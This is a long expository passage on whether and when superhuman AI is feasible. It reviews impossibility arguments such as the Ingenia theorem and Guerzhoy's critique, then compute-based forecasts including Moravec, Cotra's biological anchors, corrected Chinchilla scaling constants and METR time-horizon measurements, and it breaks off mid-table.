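Under the no-free-lunch theorems, any two methods of learning or optimisation perform equally well on average over all possible problems, weighted equally. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others. For example, suppose someone has recorded a sunrise on each of the last twenty mornings and wants to predict whether the sun will rise on the next. Only two possible 21-day records begin with twenty sunrises, one ending in a sunrise and the other in darkness. If both records count equally, predicting a sunrise is no better than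 predicting darkness.

Bruce Edmonds built on these results in 2009 to show that there is no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues observe that an algorithm could still do better than any human in every situation a human would ever encounter. It would fail only in situations that nobody meets, such as a world where the sun has risen every day until now and then stops rising for no reason. They conclude that Edmonds's argument barely constrains future AI.

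The equal weighting is also a strong assumption. Solomonoff's method of prediction avoids it by giving more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. The theorems don't apply to some kinds of problem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists results on "free lunches" in continuous spaces and in coevolution, where candidate solutions compete with one another. If equal weighting did make intelligence worthless, human intelligence would be worthless too, because a scientist's predictions, averaged over all possible worlds, would be no better than coin flips.

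### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The most detailed modern case that superhuman AI is out of reach is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

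They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, present or future. Her data consists of pairs of a situation $s$ and a behaviour $b$ that a person might show in it, drawn at random from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each situation is a string of up to $n$ bits. She has to find a program of at most $K$ bits that runs an algorithm $A$. For a new situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the algorithm must satisfy

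$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

The set $B$ contains all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that people might show in situation $s$. The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is the success rate of guessing, and the algorithm only has to beat it by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. With $n = 100$ and a margin of $1/n^2$, Ingenia's algorithm has to succeed 1.01 percent of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to produce such an algorithm every time she tries, as long as her probability of doing so also shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

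Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately give Ingenia an easier task than real engineers face. Real engineers have worse data and more ambitious goals, so if Ingenia's task is infeasible, theirs should be too.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes $n^3$ steps needs 216,000 for a problem of size 60. One that takes $2^n$ needs about $10^{18}$, or more than 36 years at a billion steps a second. The proof that Ingenia's task is intractable works by contradiction:

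1. Take another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random examples, each a string of $n$ bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two cases holds. In case 1, an efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts every label correctly. In case 2, no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must decide which case holds.
2. This problem is intractable. The result rests on work by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.
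3. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations", the labels as "behaviours" and $K$ equal to $k$.
4. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best. In case 1, a perfect program exists, so the method will almost certainly find one that beats chance. In case 2, there is nothing to find.
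5. The best program's score therefore reveals which case holds. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They argue from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. They call today's systems "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

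Even if every step holds, the theorem depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Intractability also describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, which doesn't determine how much work a particular size takes. Both $2^n$ and $2^{n/1000}$ grow exponentially, but for $n = 10{,}000$ the first has more than 3,000 digits and the second is 1,024. To show that human-level situations are out of reach, one would also need to estimate how complex they are and how many steps learning takes at that size.

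### Guerzhoy's objection

The more serious problem is in step 3, where examples from an artificial puzzle replace human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument uses $\mathcal{D}$ in two ways. It is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 5 produces no contradiction.

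Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can hold if Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution. But then the proof only shows that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known for decades. He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that a list of conditions all hold. The general problem is NP-complete, but it is easy when every condition involves only two variables, so telling whether a particular list is hard requires looking at its structure.

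Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules, for example, and a program that does the same already meets van Rooij and colleagues' standard for chess. There are 4,032 ways to name a starting square and a different finishing square. Suppose that 30 of them are legal in some position and that a person might plausibly choose five of those. Guessing among all 4,032 gives a human-like move about 0.1 percent of the time, while a short program that picks a legal move at random gives one about 17 percent of the time. If this program guesses in every situation other than chess, it still beats chance overall, provided that chess doesn't become vanishingly rare in the data. The low standard was supposed to make the theorem more powerful, but it makes the task easy for real human behaviour.

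Guerzhoy uses image recognition to show that the proof must contain an error. The proof works exactly as before if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. It would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a task that is certainly easy. Guerzhoy adds this second example because a defender could reply that the neural networks succeeded against the odds.

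One possible defence is that the proof only allows distributions of examples that a fast program can generate. If human thought is computation, human behaviour may well meet this condition. But so do the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input so that nobody can recover it. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as those outputs.

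A better defence is that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including an encryption method, so some human behaviour might really be unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers this defence but doubts that it produces an interesting result. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key that isn't in the data, no learner can predict the output, but neither can another person. If the data includes the key and the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. The training data may also already contain computer code for most of the algorithms that people actually carry out.

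Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and whether learning it is tractable remains an open question. Any particular learning method has inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, and nobody knows whether the right ones for AGI can be found. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* cites his critique as a case where formalisation helped expose flaws in a purported proof.

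Children learn to speak, joke and argue largely from a limited sample of other people's behaviour, so a feasible learner already exists for much of what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave children a head start that engineers may never reproduce. That doubt is reasonable, but it is about how hard a good learner is to find, and their theorem was supposed to show that none exists.

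Their prediction about rigorous tests has partly come true. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness (the testing software), which isn't true of human players. But with the more favourable harness, Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level. A system can therefore behave unlike people and still outperform most of them, so even a flawless proof that machines can't imitate people wouldn't show that machines can't surpass them.

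### Arguments from the design of neural networks

Other recent sceptics focus on the systems that developers now build. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. Bui describes these networks as static function approximators, a "sophisticated sponge" that can behave in complex ways but lacks the structure that intelligence requires, including the ability to reorganise itself as it works. He also rightly criticises developers who rely on the universal approximation theorem.

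Bui presents his case as a conceptual argument, not a theorem. It doesn't rule out human intelligence, because brains change their own connections. But much of it concerns "genuine understanding", which no performance test can confirm or refute, as with Searle's Chinese room. His claim about static networks is easier to examine. If a network with fixed parameters couldn't adapt to anything new, it should do badly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra did fairly well on them even when it could carry forward only its own notes. Bui could reply that the notes are an addition to the network, but then his argument applies only to networks without such additions, and developers no longer have to rely on those.

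Samadi and Schuppert (2025), in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*, make a claim that sounds more mathematical. They write that all AI algorithms "cannot extrapolate; they can only interpolate", meaning that an AI system can fill in the gaps between its training examples but can't go beyond them. They combine this with the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in possible cases as the number of variables increases. With 1,000 two-valued variables, there are about $10^{301}$ combinations, far more than any dataset could cover.

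The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to data without exploitable structure, as Samadi and Schuppert acknowledge. They think neural networks succeed with text and images because the networks' design matches the structure of the data well, and that medicine has benefited less because the match there is poor. This explanation is plausible, but it means the limit depends on the field and the algorithm, so a better algorithm could move it.

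Samadi and Schuppert assert, without deriving it, that a program can't extrapolate beyond its data unless the underlying process is smooth or the program has prior knowledge. They argue that if people supply this knowledge, the system can never surpass human expertise. That doesn't follow, because chess programs use rules that people gave them and beat every grandmaster. If the system extracts the knowledge from its data instead, they object that it can never be certain that the patterns hold outside that data. But human scientists can't be certain of this either, and they still extrapolate.

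The paper's own experiment addresses a narrower question. It compared a network of small specialised models with a single large regression model at forecasting patients' blood oxygen after a sudden change in their condition. The small models needed about 10 minutes of new data to recover their accuracy, while the single model needed about 200 minutes. This is evidence that dividing up a problem can speed up adaptation, but it doesn't test whether large AI systems can extrapolate.

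Samadi and Schuppert also predict that adding more of the same data will eventually bring only marginal improvements. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, but this gain doesn't refute the prediction because developers change their training methods as well as their data.

The claim about extrapolation is even harder to test. Samadi and Schuppert say that with very many variables, nobody can tell whether a new case lies inside or outside the range of the training data, so a defender of the claim can describe every success as interpolation and every failure as extrapolation. A researcher could prevent this by defining the boundary before training, for example by training networks of several designs only on sums of numbers with up to ten digits, then testing them on numbers with twenty. If some designs succeeded and others failed, the obstacle would lie in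 particular designs and not in AI algorithms as such.

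## Checking an extrapolation from computing power

People who argue from computing power also extrapolate. They can use a trend like Moore's law to estimate when a given amount of computation will be available, but they need a separate estimate of how much the AI system would require. Forecasters have tried to base that estimate on either the human brain or the behaviour of existing neural networks.

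### How much arithmetic a brain does

The best-known estimate starts with the retina, because engineers have written programs that do a similar job. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina processes about ten images a second and makes about a million detections of edges or motion in each.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina.
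3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so a computer would need about 100 trillion ($10^{14}$) instructions per second to match the brain.

Moravec predicted that cheap computers would reach this speed in the 2020s.

The first two steps compare nervous tissue with programs that do roughly the same work. The third assumes that brain tissue does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper (100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain) would give only 1 trillion.

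He found some support in Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 trillion instructions per second. That is about one thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought the world champion Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov applied, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

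Even a correct figure would describe only the hardware. Moravec argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines. At a million instructions per second, a vision program could track a white line, and at 100 million it could follow a road. This is good evidence that fast hardware is necessary, but not that it is enough. Several supercomputers had passed his 1980s figure by the early 2000s, although, as he points out, robotics researchers couldn't use them. By 2021 researchers no longer faced that shortage. A footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, implies that one large cluster of Google's AI chips could do about $10^{18}$ operations per second. That is 10,000 times Moravec's final figure, yet nobody had built a human-level AI.

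### Cotra's biological anchors

Evolution and learning both shaped the adult brain, so in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system, not just to run one. She considered several "biological anchors", which are different ways of counting the computation that produced human intelligence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarised them in 2022.

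| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
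| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous activity since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. She regarded the right horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. One sentence can be enough to judge a change to a model that answers true-or-false questions, while judging a change to a model that runs a company might take years.

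She then projected when a developer could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. This gave an 8 percent chance of "transformative" AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. "Transformative" here means that copies of the model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could do that without reaching superhuman general intelligence.

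The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest. That sounds like a fatal amount of uncertainty, but exponential growth crosses such gaps surprisingly quickly. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor was about 300 billion times as far away. At 3.6 times a year, developers would cover that distance in about 21 years and arrive in 2041. (Cotra's own median was later, partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.)

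The actual rate, again according to the retrospective, was 10.7 times a year, which brings the arrival forward to 2031. Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they became about 3 times as efficient. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a famous early network, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, or an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered the figure because progress on a broad system seemed likely to be slower than on a single well-defined task. Later research found that progress depends heavily on the difficulty of the task and is faster on hard tasks, because researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements.

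Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also criticised the model for using single values where it should have used ranges. With ranges, Cotra would probably have given more than a 10 percent chance to dates that forecasters now consider typical.

John Crox repeated the calculation in 2025 with the measured growth rates. He used Tom Davidson's version of the model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, and got a date of about 2030. The retrospective treats this date as a partial vindication because it agrees with current opinion. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because current opinion can't confirm that any of the anchors is the right amount of compute. The measurements confirm only how fast effective compute has grown. As Sarma and colleagues put it, the step from brain-equivalent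 compute to AGI "is assumed rather than demonstrated".

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison with the brain altogether. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in very different ways. He argues that they will also use computation in very different ways, and that people find the comparison of computing power more convincing only because they know less about it.

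He instead treats the date of AGI as depending on three things: the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Only the growth of computing power has a graph. He thinks a builder who understood intelligence well could make a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons can perform only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A computer that can perform billions of steps in sequence may be able to do the same work with much less computation.

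In the essay, which is mostly an invented dialogue, Yudkowsky has Moravec answer that evolution had no foresight, so competent engineers shouldn't need vastly more computation than it did. Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning would predict that supercomputers already match the vision and agility of spiders. This reply is effective against the idea that equal hardware soon brings equal ability. It is less effective against using the brain for a rough upper estimate of the computation needed, since the brain shows that some arrangement of that much computation is intelligent. But as with Legg's predictors, knowing that such an arrangement exists doesn't show how to find it.

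The energy comparison also leaves out that computation, unlike energy, has a measured connection to intelligence. When researchers train the same kind of network with more computation, its abilities improve. This connection supports a forecast from the trend in existing AI systems, but it doesn't support any particular number taken from biology.

Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because somebody would invent a better approach. Events so far have favored his prediction. The retrospective credits him with this but notes that no new approach has made Cotra's measurements obsolete. However, "sooner than 2050" is a much easier prediction to make than a set of growth rates and a median date. Cotra's model was wrong, but critics could identify the faulty number and replace it, as the Wright brothers could with the lift equation.

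### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

Forecasters who start from existing AI systems can use a scaling law. The most influential one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and then built a larger one called Chinchilla. Their formula has the form introduced earlier:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Here $N$ counts parameters and $D$ counts training tokens, and training compute is roughly $6ND$.

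Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which takes 100 times the compute, it gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$$

The part of the loss that developers can reduce has halved, and the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the right token has risen from 14.4 to 16.3 percent. This is a small gain from 100 times the compute, although small changes in average loss can accompany large changes in ability.

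The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the original results by measuring the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs, then repeated the fit and got a different curve. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 also introduced an error of about 13 percent in the data term for a typical dataset. The stated uncertainty was far too small, since the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify it.

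| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss, $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two curves differ by only 0.03 for Chinchilla but by 0.08 for the larger model. Before rounding, the published constants give the larger model a loss of 1.814. This is slightly below 1.817, the floor that the corrected constants give for an infinitely large model with infinite data. That floor has a standard error of 0.03, so it could be a little lower. Even so, a developer who used the published curve would have expected a loss that may be impossible for any model of this type.

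The formula also tells developers how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. Suppose that a developer makes the model 1 percent bigger and uses 1 percent less data, so that the compute stays the same. The model term then shrinks by about $\alpha$ percent and the data term grows by about $\beta$ percent. At the best division these changes cancel:

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

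For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give 0.028 on each side, so its split between parameters and data was close to ideal. The published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that it needed much more data. Under those constants, the best ratio at this scale would be about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, a ratio that Hoffmann's team had found by two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal.

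Before Chinchilla, developers followed a 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had extrapolated from models that were still early in their training, and so recommended training models that were too large on too little data. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Loss fell smoothly in those years, but developers were wrong about how to lower it with the least computing power.

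### What developers use now

Developers no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter, because that ratio minimises only the cost of training. A company that serves millions of users also pays every time the model runs, so it prefers a smaller model trained on more tokens. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training would take 30 percent more compute, but the model would cost about half as much to run.

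The original formula becomes less accurate with such long training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models continue to learn, but more slowly than the formula predicts, and that no version of the curve fitted the longest runs of a 150-million-parameter model well. The constants also depend on the training text. For a budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares Hoffmann's recommendation of 40 billion parameters, based on the MassiveWeb dataset, with another of 73 billion, based on the C4 dataset and a different fitting method.

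Researchers have therefore added terms to the formula for particular purposes. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for instance, separates the amount of unique text from the total amount a model processes. The two differ when developers run out of new text and repeat what they have. Chinchilla's data can't show the effect of repetition because each of its models processed its text only once.

### Why loss might follow a power law

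In a power law, every doubling of the input shrinks the remaining error by the same percentage. If researchers knew why loss behaves this way, they could say how far the law should extend. At least two explanations are plausible.

One derivation starts from how often patterns occur in text, which contains an enormous number of them, from common grammar to obscure facts. Suppose that the $k$-th most common pattern is needed with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1.35}$, and that a model of size $N$ learns the $N$ most common ones. The frequencies of the patterns it hasn't learned then add up to a total roughly proportional to $1/N^{0.35}$, and 0.35 is close to the Chinchilla exponent.

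The other explanation is geometric. A network predicts a new case from similar cases in its training data, so its error depends on how near those cases are. If the data varies in $d$ independent ways, the typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks in proportion to $1/D^{1/d}$, where $D$ is the number of examples. When $d$ is 10, halving that distance takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many examples. If error is proportional to some power of the distance, it follows a power law in $D$.

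Both explanations are conditional theorems, so neither guarantees that the law continues. In the first, the curve bends if the rarer patterns become less frequent at a different rate, or if the data doesn't contain the patterns that expert work requires. In the second, it bends if harder material varies in more ways. Researchers mostly test these assumptions by checking whether loss still follows the curve, so the explanations can't yet provide independent evidence about models much larger than today's.

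### From loss to ability

Even if a scaling law held forever, it would only predict the average loss over tokens, and very different improvements can lower that average by the same amount. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a difficult problem. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1 to 90 percent, its average loss falls by 0.045. The loss might fall by the same amount if the model gets slightly better at choosing between "big" and "large". A developer who knows only the loss can't tell which of these improvements the model has made.

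Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to get around this in 2023 with what they called the "direct approach". Instead of predicting each ability separately, it uses a scaling law to put a bound on the compute needed to imitate human work. The reasoning can be reconstructed like this, with figures chosen here for illustration:

1. The quantity $L - E$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the way people actually write.
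2. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a passage by a person and knows how likely a person and the model would each be to write it. On average, every token adds $L - E$ to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the person.
3. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the judge needs a total of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. The number of tokens required is therefore

$$k = \frac{\ln 20}{L - E}$$

4. If a task takes fewer than $k$ tokens, the judge can't reliably tell the model's work from a person's, so the model must do the task about as well as people do.
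5. The scaling law gives the compute at which $k$ is as long as the task.

With the corrected constants, a judge would need about 19 tokens to recognise that Chinchilla hadn't written a passage, or 43 if the model had 100 times the compute. A developer would need about $10^{39}$ FLOP to produce a 10,000-token research paper that the judge couldn't identify as a model's. That is an upper bound on the compute needed for such research, because a model might do excellent research while having recognisable habits, such as using too many semicolons.

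The bound is very sensitive to the fit. With the published Chinchilla constants, the same paper would require about $5 \times 10^{42}$ FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much. The bound also assumes that $E$ is the true unpredictability of human writing, but in the formula $E$ is only the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. If the curve flattened just 0.03 above the true value, the judge could identify the model within about 100 tokens, no matter how much compute the developer used, and there would be no bound for longer tasks. The standard error of $E$ is also 0.03, so the existing data can't rule this out.

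The direct approach has stated assumptions and makes no use of the brain, but it applies the formula at losses far closer to the floor than any Hoffmann's team observed. It also addresses only how well a system can match human work, not whether training on that work prevents the system from surpassing it.

The more common method is to fit a curve to the scores on each task. Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably. A developer can therefore reasonably use this method for a task where it has already predicted larger models' scores correctly, but can't reasonably assume that it will work as well on a new task.

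Reinforcement learning, which developers now add after training on text, loosens the connection further, because neither $N$ nor $D$ in the Chinchilla formula measures how much of it a model has had. Ordinary text also gives the model something to learn from at every token, while a pass or fail at the end of a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one bit. A FLOP used for reinforcement learning therefore isn't equivalent to a FLOP used for training on text. To fit a scaling law for reinforcement learning, researchers would have to keep the tasks, rewards and starting model the same and vary only the compute. Even then, success on problems with clear answers might not carry over to other problems.

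According to the retrospective on Cotra's forecast, the length of tasks that AI systems could complete rose faster from around 2024, when developers began to let models do more computation while answering. The Chinchilla formula would not have predicted this, because it covers only training. A forecast based on loss can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

### Counting orders of magnitude

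Developers often argue more simply, by counting the factors of ten by which training has grown and is likely to grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known such count in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Sarma and colleagues associate him with the "scaling maximalists", who expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly from larger versions of current systems. With the growth rates from the retrospective, an argument of this type runs as follows.

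| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows about 3.6 times a year | Measured |
| Better algorithms make each operation about 3 times as effective each year | Measured, but less directly |
| Effective compute will therefore grow about 13,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, in four years | Extrapolation of the two trends |
| Loss will continue to fall as it has before | Fitted model, used outside its range |
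| An earlier increase of this size took AI from a child's level to a student's | Analogy |
| The next increase will take it from a student's level to an expert's or beyond | Extrapolation of the analogy |

The first step has the best support. Sarma and colleagues give a somewhat higher growth rate, of four to six times a year since 2010. The second step is less certain, because researchers measure improvements in algorithms by how much less compute the new algorithms need to match an older model's performance. They can't measure that saving at a level of performance no model has reached, and the developer's conclusion is about such a level.

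The argument depends most on its last two steps, which have the weakest support. A child who becomes a student improves at nearly everything, while an AI system may pass a university examination and still fail at a simple game. The steps between human levels also aren't equal. A model that rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile of human performers on a test can't rise another 80 percentiles, so "the same improvement again" has no meaning on that scale. Measuring improvement by loss avoids this problem, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. By the corrected formula, using 10,000 times as much computing power as Chinchilla would lower the loss from 1.97 to about 1.85, and nobody knows whether that is low enough for expert ability.

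None of this makes the conclusion improbable. Large increases in effective compute have repeatedly brought new abilities, and a developer can reasonably expect more of them. But the precision of the first three steps shouldn't increase anyone's confidence in the last two.

### How long the growth can last

An extrapolation from compute also assumes that developers will keep getting more of it. Training data may become scarce before compute does. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the text required grows about 1.9-fold a year. After ten years, a developer would need about 600 times as much text. For a model that started with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that would be roughly 850 trillion. Developers now tend to use 100 or more tokens per parameter, which increases the demand. They can repeat text, have models generate it, or shift compute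 to reinforcement learning, but the original scaling law doesn't cover these methods.

Predictions that chips are about to stop improving have often been wrong. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers published detailed arguments that components could not get much smaller than about 3 micrometres. Manufacturers solved the problems, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, when components were approaching 0.1 micrometres, and he was right to doubt them.

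Better chips, however, account for only part of the growth in training compute. Developers have also spent more money and trained models for longer, and neither can increase indefinitely. Training runs can lengthen from three months to a year, but a company that trained one model for ten years would be overtaken by rivals who started later with better chips and algorithms.

Money and electricity set firmer limits. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues estimated that the largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If this doubled every year, it would exceed the annual output of the American economy within seven years. Cotra assumed that no developer would spend more than 1 percent of the largest country's output on a training run. For electricity, suppose that compute continues to grow 3.6 times a year while chips become 1.4 times (an invented figure)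 as energy-efficient each year. A developer that now trains on a site using one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need more than 100 gigawatts in five years.

Companies may be spending this much because they have good reasons to expect AGI, but Sarma and colleagues point out that they may also be afraid of falling behind their competitors, and that the largest investors often make the boldest forecasts. If investors lost patience, compute would grow more slowly even if every scaling law held, and better algorithms would have to make up the shortfall.

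## Checking an extrapolation from measured task performance

A forecaster can also extrapolate from what AI systems have done, without using compute. This avoids the doubtful step of inferring ability from loss, because the data already measure ability. The best-known data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every few months. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario AI 2027, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

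### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
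2. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model with tools and a program that lets it work in many steps. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the 50% time horizon.
5. It plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

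One can write the curve in step 3 as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two numbers imply that $b$ is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly one chance in four on an eight-hour task.

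A horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems are also not equivalent to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats the method as an application of item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes people. This works well only if tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for an AI system, and often they aren't. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would therefore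 gain nothing by rerunning the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

### The measurements up to November 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later models could complete nearly all of the tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Task suite |
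|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | Original |
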